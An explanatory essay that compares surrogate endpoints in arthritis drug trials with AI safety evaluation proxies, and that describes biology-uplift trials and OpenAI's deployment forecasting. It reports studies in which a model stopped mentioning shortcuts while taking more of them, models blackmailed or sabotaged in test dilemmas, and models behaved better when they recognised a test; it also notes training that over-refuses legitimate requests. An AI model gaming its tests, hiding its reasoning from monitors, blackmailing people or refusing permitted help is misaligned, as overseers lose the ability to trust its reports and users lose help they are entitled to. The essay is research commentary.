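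The same thing could happen if someone combined trials of weak and strong arthritis drugs. The strong drugs would relieve symptoms more and protect joints better, so the correlation could be high even if symptoms did not predict which of the strong drugs protected joints best. Bujkiewicz, Jackson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Bivariate network meta-analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* that the association may vary between treatments, which limits methods that assume it is the same for all of them.

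Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case, in which one class had an R² of 0.72 and the other had 0.02. Combining them gave an R² of 0.27, which describes neither class. A release rule based on the combined data was meant to keep the error rate below 5%, but its error rate was 10.6% in the class with the lower R². A rule based on that class alone would have sent every change to an A/B test. Analysts therefore have to define the classes before they look at the results.

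Schultzberg tried the whole method on real data from Upworthy, a US website that tested alternative headlines for its articles. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. The score would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify skipping the A/B test, so no headline change qualified.

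Measurement error would have reduced R² by only about a third, so it is not the main explanation. More likely, the score and the outcome measured different things, since a headline that withholds information can attract clicks. The result is an example of a precisely measured score predicting poorly, but it is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general because the changes were to headlines rather than AI systems. Each of the ten classes of headline change also contained only 9 to 27 changes, too few to analyse separately with any confidence.

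### What safety evaluators would need

The method is easy to adapt to AI safety, but the data are much harder to get. For each change to a system, an evaluator would record the effect on a proxy, such as the refusal rate, and on the number of people harmed.

A hundred experiments like the earlier example, in which a safeguard halves a rare harm, would need about 19 million users. Most changes to a system probably have smaller effects, so testing them would require larger groups. A developer would also have to find a hundred comparable changes. New refusal training, a filter on replies and a switch to a different model could all raise the refusal rate, but the same rise is unlikely to come with the same change in harm in each case.

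Developers also have good reasons not to try changes that look dangerous. The available data would then come mostly from changes that scored well on safety tests, and these can't show what happens when a score falls. Arthritis researchers have a similar problem now that they can't leave patients on placebo for long.

A product team whose score proves uninformative can run an A/B test instead. For a severe harm this would be unsafe, because the experiment would expose real people to the danger that the evaluation was supposed to detect beforehand. The method therefore works best for harms that are frequent, fairly minor and quick to appear, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and worst for the catastrophes that many safety researchers worry about most.

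### Why comparing models is a poor substitute

Safety scores exist for dozens of AI models, so an evaluator could check whether models with better scores cause fewer incidents, instead of whether changes in the score predict changes in incidents. Schultzberg regards comparisons across models as the extreme case of combining different classes, because models differ in so many ways at once.

General capability is one of the most important of these differences. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of open models. About half of the benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, correlated strongly with general capability. Tests of bias were only weakly related to it, and more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A developer could therefore report progress on some safety benchmarks just by training a more capable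 model.

Capability could also create a misleading link between scores and harm. Suppose more capable models score higher on truthfulness and come from companies that monitor their users more closely. Models with high truthfulness scores would then be involved in fewer incidents, even if truthfulness itself prevented none. In that case, training an existing model to score higher on truthfulness would not reduce harm.

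Later work suggests the link with capability depends on the test and on how testers calculate the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a rank correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. For accuracy on the safe records alone, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested.

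The benchmarks also rank models differently. Among 18 models tested on three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But it was the worst at recognising safe records as safe on R-Judge, getting only 4% right, and second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Any failure to complete the task improves a model's AgentHarm score, so a model may look safe partly because it is incompetent.

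With so few models, correlations are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, and the 18-model correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out.

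A study of 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), found a similar lack of agreement. Capability benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept usually rank models in similar order. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often do not, and some pairs rank models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. These concepts may have several parts, so the disagreement does not prove that the tests are badly made. But evidence that one refusal benchmark predicts harm does not show that another does.

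*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions as agents, found only a weak relationship between that tendency and general capability. This makes the benchmark less likely to be just another capability test, but a weak link with capability is not evidence that a score predicts harm, because the score could be unrelated to both.

After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.72, between AgentHarm and a test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safeguards. We would expect some agreement because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, but neither measures whether anyone comes to harm.

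## Checking how the intervention moves the proxy

Trial-level evidence predicts a new drug's effect only if the drug works like those already tested, so researchers have to check how it changes the proxy. A drug can lower CRP by reducing inflammation in the joint or by stopping the liver from making CRP, and the laboratory measures the same fall either way.

### Four routes to a wrong answer

In a 1996 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets explained why proxies that predict an outcome so often mislead in trials. "A correlate does not a surrogate make," they wrote. In the ideal case, the disease causes the outcome only through the proxy, and the treatment also works only through the proxy. They described four ways real cases can differ from this ideal.

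| Route | Consequence of relying on the proxy |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the proxy, but the proxy is a by-product of the disease and does not lead to the outcome | The benefit looks too large |
| The disease leads to the outcome in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the proxy | The benefit looks too large |
| The treatment affects the outcome in a way that the proxy does not record | The benefit looks too small |
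| The treatment also has effects unrelated to the disease | Researchers miss side effects |

In the worst case, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the proxy and patients with better proxy values have better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and side effects are one cause of it. In a randomised trial, hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin caused more cardiac events than a placebo. Doctors had long assumed that hormone replacement therapy would protect women from heart disease after the menopause, partly because it lowers cholesterol and people with low cholesterol have a lower risk.

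The paradox can also occur without any side effect, as in this invented example of a drug that lowers CRP.

| | Share of patients | Change in CRP on the drug | Damage per 1 mg/L of CRP | Change in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammation drives the damage | 50% | +5 mg/L | 0.4 Sharp points | +2 points |
| The damage has other causes | 50% | −15 mg/L | 0 | 0 |
| Average | – | −5 mg/L | 0.2 Sharp points | +1 point |

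The drug adds 1 point of damage, although someone who knew only the averages would expect it to prevent 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. This happens because the drug lowers CRP only in patients whose joint damage does not depend on CRP. A chatbot filter could fail in the same way if it stopped many clumsy requests from curious people but let through a few more from competent criminals.

### Tocilizumab and the blood tests

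Tocilizumab blocks the interleukin-6 receptor. *Tocilizumab for the Treatment of Rheumatoid Arthritis and Other Systemic Autoimmune Diseases* (Ogata and Tanaka, 2012) reports that interleukin-6 promotes inflammation in an arthritic joint and makes synovial cells multiply, so there is good reason to expect the drug to treat the disease. But the liver also needs interleukin-6 to make CRP, so the drug would lower CRP even in a patient whose joints did not respond. It also lowers the ESR, because the liver needs interleukin-6 to raise fibrinogen.

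This can make DAS28 misleading. For example, a hypothetical patient has three tender joints, two swollen joints and a self-rating of 30 out of 100, which counts as 3 out of 10 in the CDAI. The doctor's rating is also 3 out of 10. On tocilizumab, the patient's ESR falls from 40 to 3 and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After | Cut-off for remission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS28 | 4.37 | 2.55 | Below 2.6 |
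| CDAI | 11 | 11 | 2.8 or less |

The patient is now in remission according to DAS28, but still has the same five bad joint findings as before. The CDAI, a sum of joint counts and ratings, has not changed.

Real patients on tocilizumab show a similar gap. In *Serum levels of reactive oxygen metabolites at 12 weeks during tocilizumab therapy*, about 83% of 46 patients were in remission by DAS28 after a year, but only 48% were by the CDAI. Ogata and Tanaka report that in TAMARA, a German study of 286 patients in routine care, 47.6% were in remission by DAS28 after 24 weeks and 24.1% by the CDAI.

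The liver effect explains only part of the gap, because the CDAI's definition of remission is stricter for any drug. The CDAI does not include a blood test, and its mean among the 46 patients fell from 17.6 to 5.9, so these figures do not mean that tocilizumab works badly.

A better way to isolate the liver effect is to compare tocilizumab with drugs that do not block interleukin-6. *Comparative Effectiveness of Tocilizumab and TNF Inhibitors in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients* did this with a Portuguese register. After six months, more patients on tocilizumab than on TNF blockers were in remission by DAS28, while similar shares were in remission by the CDAI. However, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, tocilizumab was ahead on the CDAI as well. The two kinds of drug had similar results only on the strictest definition of remission, which requires every component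 to be close to normal. The blood test therefore probably explains part of tocilizumab's lead on DAS28, but we cannot tell how large a part from the register, because doctors chose the treatments.

*Evaluation of newly proposed remission cut-points for disease activity score* warns of the same problem with JAK inhibitors. The obvious remedy is the CDAI, which these drugs can improve only through the joint counts or the two ratings. However, a doctor who sees a CRP close to zero can guess that the patient is on tocilizumab and may rate them more generously, so trial assessors should not see the blood results.

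Tocilizumab also makes CRP less useful as a warning of infection. Doctors normally expect pneumonia to raise CRP, but it may stay low in a patient taking tocilizumab because the drug blocks the signal to the liver. Infections were the most common serious adverse event among 3,881 Japanese patients whom Ogata and Tanaka describe, at 9 per 100 patient-years.

### Protection that symptoms do not reveal

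Tocilizumab's effect on the blood tests could make the drug look better than it is. Its effect on bone is an example of the opposite error, where a drug looks worse than it is. In the LITHE trial, investigators added tocilizumab or a placebo to the methotrexate of patients whose disease was still active. *Tocilizumab inhibits progression of joint damage in rheumatoid arthritis* (2012) analyses a random 90% of the data, from 531 patients, and groups the patients by how active their disease was.

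| Mean worsening of the X-ray score in a year | Methotrexate and placebo | Methotrexate and tocilizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Remission or low disease activity | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate or high disease activity | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| All patients | 0.90 | 0.29 |

Patients whose disease stayed active on tocilizumab had no more damage than patients who were doing well on methotrexate alone. The difference between the treatments was significant in patients with active disease but not in the others, who had little damage to prevent. The trial and ATTRACT used different versions of the Sharp score, so their scores are not directly comparable.

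In patients on methotrexate alone, joint damage still correlated weakly with disease activity. The correlations with activity scores after a year were between 0.26 and 0.28, so activity accounted for 7% or 8% of the variation in damage. In patients on tocilizumab, no clinical or blood measure correlated significantly with damage. That group had 414 patients, enough for even a correlation of about 0.1 to be significant, but their joints deteriorated so little that there was little variation to predict. The comparison also has the same weakness as the analysis of infliximab's non-responders, because it groups patients by what happened after treatment began.

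Bone-dissolving cells need a protein called RANKL to form and survive. According to *RANKL is a therapeutic target of bone destruction in rheumatoid arthritis*, interleukin-6 causes cells in the synovium to make more RANKL. Tocilizumab could plausibly therefore reduce bone loss in a joint that is still swollen for other reasons.

A researcher who relied on CRP could therefore overestimate how much tocilizumab relieves the disease, while one who relied on swelling and pain could underestimate how well it protects bone. DAS28 includes both kinds of measure, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

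### Denosumab and the two halves of the Sharp score

Denosumab is an antibody that binds RANKL, and doctors mainly prescribe it for osteoporosis. It acts on one of the last steps before bone loss and does not reduce inflammation, so it is a fairly clean test of whether a drug can protect bone without relieving symptoms.

DRIVE, a trial in 350 Japanese patients, compared a placebo with three schedules of denosumab. Nearly all the patients also took methotrexate.

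| Result after a year | Placebo | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean worsening of the erosion score | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Patients whose erosions did not progress | 62.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% | 83.5% |

All three schedules significantly slowed erosion, but none made a significant difference to DAS28 or the HAQ-DI. A few of the ACR20 comparisons favoured denosumab, including one after a year for the most frequent injections (p = 0.047), but the investigators made many such comparisons and found no difference in any component of the ACR response. A company that had tested denosumab only on symptoms would have concluded that it didn't work for arthritis and dropped it.

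Denosumab also had no obvious effect on cartilage. Joint-space narrowing, the other half of the Sharp score, progressed about as much with the drug as without it. *The Efficacy of Denosumab in Patients With Rheumatoid Arthritis* pooled trials and also found that denosumab reduced the worsening of the erosion score by 0.62 points, while its effect on narrowing compared with placebo was 0.04 points (95% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.22 to a harm of 0.14). A modest effect on cartilage is still possible, but an effect as large as the one on erosions is very unlikely. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Denosumab suppresses erosions but has no effect on articular signs and symptoms* (2008) took an earlier trial as a sign that different mechanisms destroy bone and cartilage.

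A trial that counted only erosions would thus have made denosumab seem to protect the whole joint. The total Sharp score improved by 0.63 points in the pooled trials, but almost all of that came from the erosion half, so a reader who saw only the total could not tell that the cartilage was no better off. This is a practical reason for the EMA's demand that companies report the two halves of the score separately.

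Showing that slower erosion helps patients is harder. The most frequent injections prevented 0.90 erosion points in a year. Under the two earlier estimates of how much disability is associated with each Sharp point, that corresponds to between 0.002 and 0.009 points on the HAQ-DI, far too little for any trial to detect. If the same benefit continued for 20 years, it would total between 0.03 and 0.18 points. Both estimates come from patients whose erosions and joint-space narrowing mostly worsened together, so they may not hold for a drug that stops only one of them.

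### Glucocorticoids and the harms outside the score

Glucocorticoids both relieve symptoms and slow the joint damage seen on X-rays. In a two-year trial described in *Use of corticoids and non-steroidal anti-inflammatories in the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis*, patients with early disease had significantly less erosive damage if they took 10 mg of prednisone a day with their methotrexate. The review rated all but one of its glucocorticoid trials at high risk of bias, but a later trial, GLORIA, also found benefits when it compared 5 mg of prednisolone a day with a placebo in patients aged 65 or over. *Benefits and Complications of Long-Term Low-Dose Glucocorticoids in Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports that after two years the drug had reduced disease activity and slowed joint damage.

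Glucocorticoids such as prednisolone act on much more than the joints. They weaken the body's defences against infection and can thin bones, and no activity score or hand X-ray is designed to detect either effect. A doctor who looked only at these proxies would prescribe prednisolone to nearly every patient.

GLORIA's protocol, *Harm, benefit and costs associated with low-dose glucocorticoids*, set two primary outcomes, the average DAS28 over two years and the occurrence of serious adverse events or of events on a list drawn up beforehand. More patients on prednisolone had such events, mostly infections that were not severe. In the earlier trial of 10 mg, adverse events had been similar in both groups. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because GLORIA's patients were older and its investigators were looking for particular harms.

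The effect on bone was small. *The Effect of Anti-rheumatic Drugs on the Skeleton* reports a loss of about 1% in lower-spine bone density, with no difference at the hip or in symptomatic fractures, though two years may be too short for a difference in fractures to appear. *Changes in bone mineral density and fractures* combined individual patients' data from several trials and found no group that was substantially more vulnerable to this bone loss.

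An AI developer could copy GLORIA's design. Training a chatbot to refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse someone who has taken too many painkillers and asks what dose is dangerous. The refusal rate on harmful requests would go up without reflecting this mistake, so the developer would have to decide in advance to count wrongly refused requests too, and give them equal weight when judging the change.

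### A penalty that hid the symptom

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of trouble. One sign is a plan to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job. The number of shortcuts a model mentions is a proxy for the number it takes.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked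 only at the reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded.

As a rough estimate, suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while the proxy improved.

This run was small and wasn't part of training any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The causal claim is stronger because Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could not act on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

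The penalty acted on the sign of the problem, much as tocilizumab acts on CRP, except that tocilizumab also treats the disease. Google could see what had happened because it also had the solutions themselves, which the penalty did not directly affect. The CDAI provides a similar check on tocilizumab because it measures disease activity without using CRP.

Models probably differ in how easily their reasoning can diverge from their behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist.

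### Two kinds of training with the same score

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several ways of improving the same test score. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of text, measuring the size of each set in tokens (words or parts of words).

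| Additional training | Size of the training set | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these, again with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

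The last two rows have nearly the same score, but the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment of behaviour, even though its training contained no scenes in which the AI itself was tempted. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in audits the researchers had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

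Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence from outside the experiment. Its training included dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The test score fails Prentice's fourth condition because predicting harm also requires knowing how the developer achieved the score. A score of 1% is more reassuring after training on advice than after training on the kind of dilemma used in the test.

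The reasons given in the training data seem to matter more than how closely the data resembles the test. For the advice set, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although these texts look nothing like the tests.

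The separate audits are themselves proxies. They cover more situations than the tests do, but their cases are also artificial, and Anthropic was evaluating its own models. The experiment shows that models with the same score can behave differently elsewhere, but how much real harm either kind of training prevents remains unknown.

The effect of training can also depend on the model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. A developer who has checked a score on one model therefore cannot assume that the same training will affect another model the same way.

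### When a model recognises a test

A patient's CRP level does not depend on whether they know about the blood test. Some other medical measurements are affected by the act of measuring. Some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor takes it, and patients may play down their pain to please a nurse. An AI model can react to being measured much more strongly. It may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. Its score would then reflect its behaviour under observation, while the harm depends on how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real.

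If a model suspects it is being tested in 95 of 100 evaluation cases, evaluators have only five cases that show how it behaves without that suspicion, which is too few for a useful comparison.

A model's test results could still be a fair guide if it acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test just as often in real use. But evaluators cannot assume either, and larger tests would not help. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases and 1% of cases that it recognises as tests, running ten thousand more of those tests will only give a more precise estimate of the 1%.

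Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for good behaviour in test-like situations can earn the reward either by behaving well everywhere or by learning to recognise those situations and behaving well only in them. Researchers often detect this recognition by reading the model's reasoning, but Google's accidental penalty suggests that training pressure on the reasoning can remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

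### When to validate a score again

Tocilizumab, denosumab and prednisolone affect the usual measures of arthritis differently. Evidence that DAS28 predicts joint damage in patients on methotrexate is therefore weak evidence that it does so in patients on an interleukin-6 blocker such as tocilizumab. Similarly, an AI safety proxy validated for one class of intervention should be validated again for another. An intervention belongs to a new class if it could change the score through a different mechanism, and evaluators can often tell whether it could before they collect any data on harm.

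| Change to the AI system | How the score could improve without less harm | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts like those in the test | The model learns to refuse those wordings | Prompts from people who have not seen the training data |
| A filter that blocks replies with certain words | Harmful replies use other words | Volunteers try to complete a harmful task with the replies that get through |
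| A penalty on written reasoning | The model stops mentioning what it does | Inspection of its actions and finished work |
| Choosing the best-scoring of many versions | The winner was lucky | New prompts that played no part in the choice |

A score that a developer uses in training always needs an independent measure, because training will exploit any route to a higher score, including those that nobody thought of. Drug companies face a milder form of this problem. They cannot adjust a drug thousands of times until a patient's DAS28 comes out right, whereas AI developers can do something close to that with a model.

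Choosing between finished versions of a model is the mildest use of a score, but even that distorts it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each of which fails 5% of the time, and tests each on 400 prompts. The results will vary by chance, and the best version will on average appear to fail about 3% of the time. On 400 new prompts, it would fail about 5% of the time. But if the developer discards that version and tries others until one does well on the new prompts, the developer has used those prompts for selection too and needs another set.

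## Comparing AI safety scores with measured outcomes

Two recent projects compared AI test results with outcomes closer to harm, though neither measured harm to anyone. In a randomised trial, models that had beaten most virologists on a written test gave beginners no clear advantage in a biology laboratory. OpenAI forecast how often its own models would misbehave with real users and then checked. Most of its forecasts were within a factor of five of the actual rate, but one was far too low.

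### From a written test to the laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Testers can't let people try to make one, so they use proxies such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

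That score describes only the model. To find out what a beginner could do with a model's help, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The investigators used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' abilities and not the companies' safeguards.

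*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how many participants succeeded at tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received goals but no instructions. The people who assessed the results did not know which group a participant belonged to.

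| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet alone (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the investigators had registered before the trial began. Four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A one-sided test of whether AI helped gave P = 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

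Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. They succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the group without AI. When the investigators divided the tasks into 22 steps, the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for all but one step. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

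The investigators chose this combined analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. They also found a significant advantage in growing cells, 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025), among participants who had attended at least 35 sessions. But this was one of several comparisons, and because attendance happens after random assignment, it has the same weakness as the comparison between infliximab's non-responders.

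### What nine completions can show

With only nine completions, one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The confidence interval is consistent with AI lowering the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

The investigators had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, many more than did. At the completion rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the rule of thumb for X-ray trials, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 330 people per group. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

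We cannot use the trial to check the benchmark against Prentice's conditions either, because the trial did not establish that access to AI changes how many people finish. It also compared AI with no AI, while developers use benchmarks to compare one model with another. To estimate trial-level association, we would need a series of similar trials using models with different scores.

Participants' use of the models varied widely, but heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

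### Larger gains at the computer

In a second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on computer tasks instead. They gave them questions and projects from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had several AI models as well as the internet, and others had the internet alone. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, an AI data company, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

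AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' extra time may explain part of their lead.

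Models working alone often did even better than novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices evidently did not make full use of the models.

The one benchmark where AI did not help was a long virology design task, on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the method. Perhaps AI helped on the other benchmarks mainly by finding the right information, which participants already had for this task. But the result is hard to interpret, because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

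The study's other weaknesses are that only ten people did the written questions and that participants knew whether they had AI. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit in the laboratory. The upper limit of 2.62 on the ratio of success rates in Active Site's trial corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3, so the two studies' intervals barely overlap. Differences in people and tasks may explain some of the gap. In this comparison, the outcome improved less than the proxy suggested, if it improved at all, whereas joints in ATTRACT improved more than symptoms suggested.

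Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is a reason for caution about relying on refusal rates, but the measure is indirect because a participant who never complained about a safeguard may never have triggered one.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The weak result in the laboratory has two main explanations. Novices may have lacked manual skills that no text can teach, or the models may have given bad advice, in which case better models would help more.

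Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in November 2026, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most failed at the hands-on stage. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%.

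The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

The 41% probably overestimates what the other participants would have achieved with a correct plan, because those who worked out the right approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the claim that hands-on skill will protect us whatever the models can do. It also means that the relationship between benchmark scores and laboratory success may change between generations of models, much as the relationship between DAS28 and joint damage changes between classes of drug.

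Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, according to Hong and colleagues. Because the trial tested novices, it also doesn't show how much AI helps experts, who can spot wrong advice and ask better questions. Someone who already has the manual skills may lack only the knowledge a model can supply.

### From a trial result to an outbreak

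Success in a laboratory is still a proxy for harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the trial's result and to say how it would affect their estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

| | Forecast success with internet alone | Forecast success with AI |
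|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people had expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, but with only 17 virologists, the comparison between groups is uncertain.

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial, the median was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. In these answers, each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk.

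Rheumatologists used patient data to calculate a comparable figure, the amount of disability associated with each Sharp point. The figure for outbreaks comes entirely from forecasters' judgement, and the forecasters disagreed widely at first. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. Their estimates became more similar after they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, but agreement among forecasters does not validate the link to outbreaks.

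### Fitting trials around model releases

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, points out that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a trial like this takes many months to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone.

The organiser therefore proposes running trials about every six months and using them to validate the benchmarks that companies apply to each new model between trials. Surrogate endpoints are meant to be used this way. However, the plan depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial turns out badly, and a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) cannot take them back.

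Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million to develop the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A team of four worked on it for over a year, and studies of expert teams would be harder to design and recruit for.

The organiser also warns against treating a trial as conclusive. A trial could underestimate the danger because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI, and because other companies may build tools that make a model more useful months after its release. It could also overestimate the danger, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a person working alone would have to obtain. For these reasons the organiser wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

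### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI took a different approach in June 2026 by studying how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a five-step method.

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
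2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known kind, an AI grader decides whether each reply shows it. The share of replies that do is the forecast for the new model.
5. If the company releases the model, the same grader marks a sample of its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

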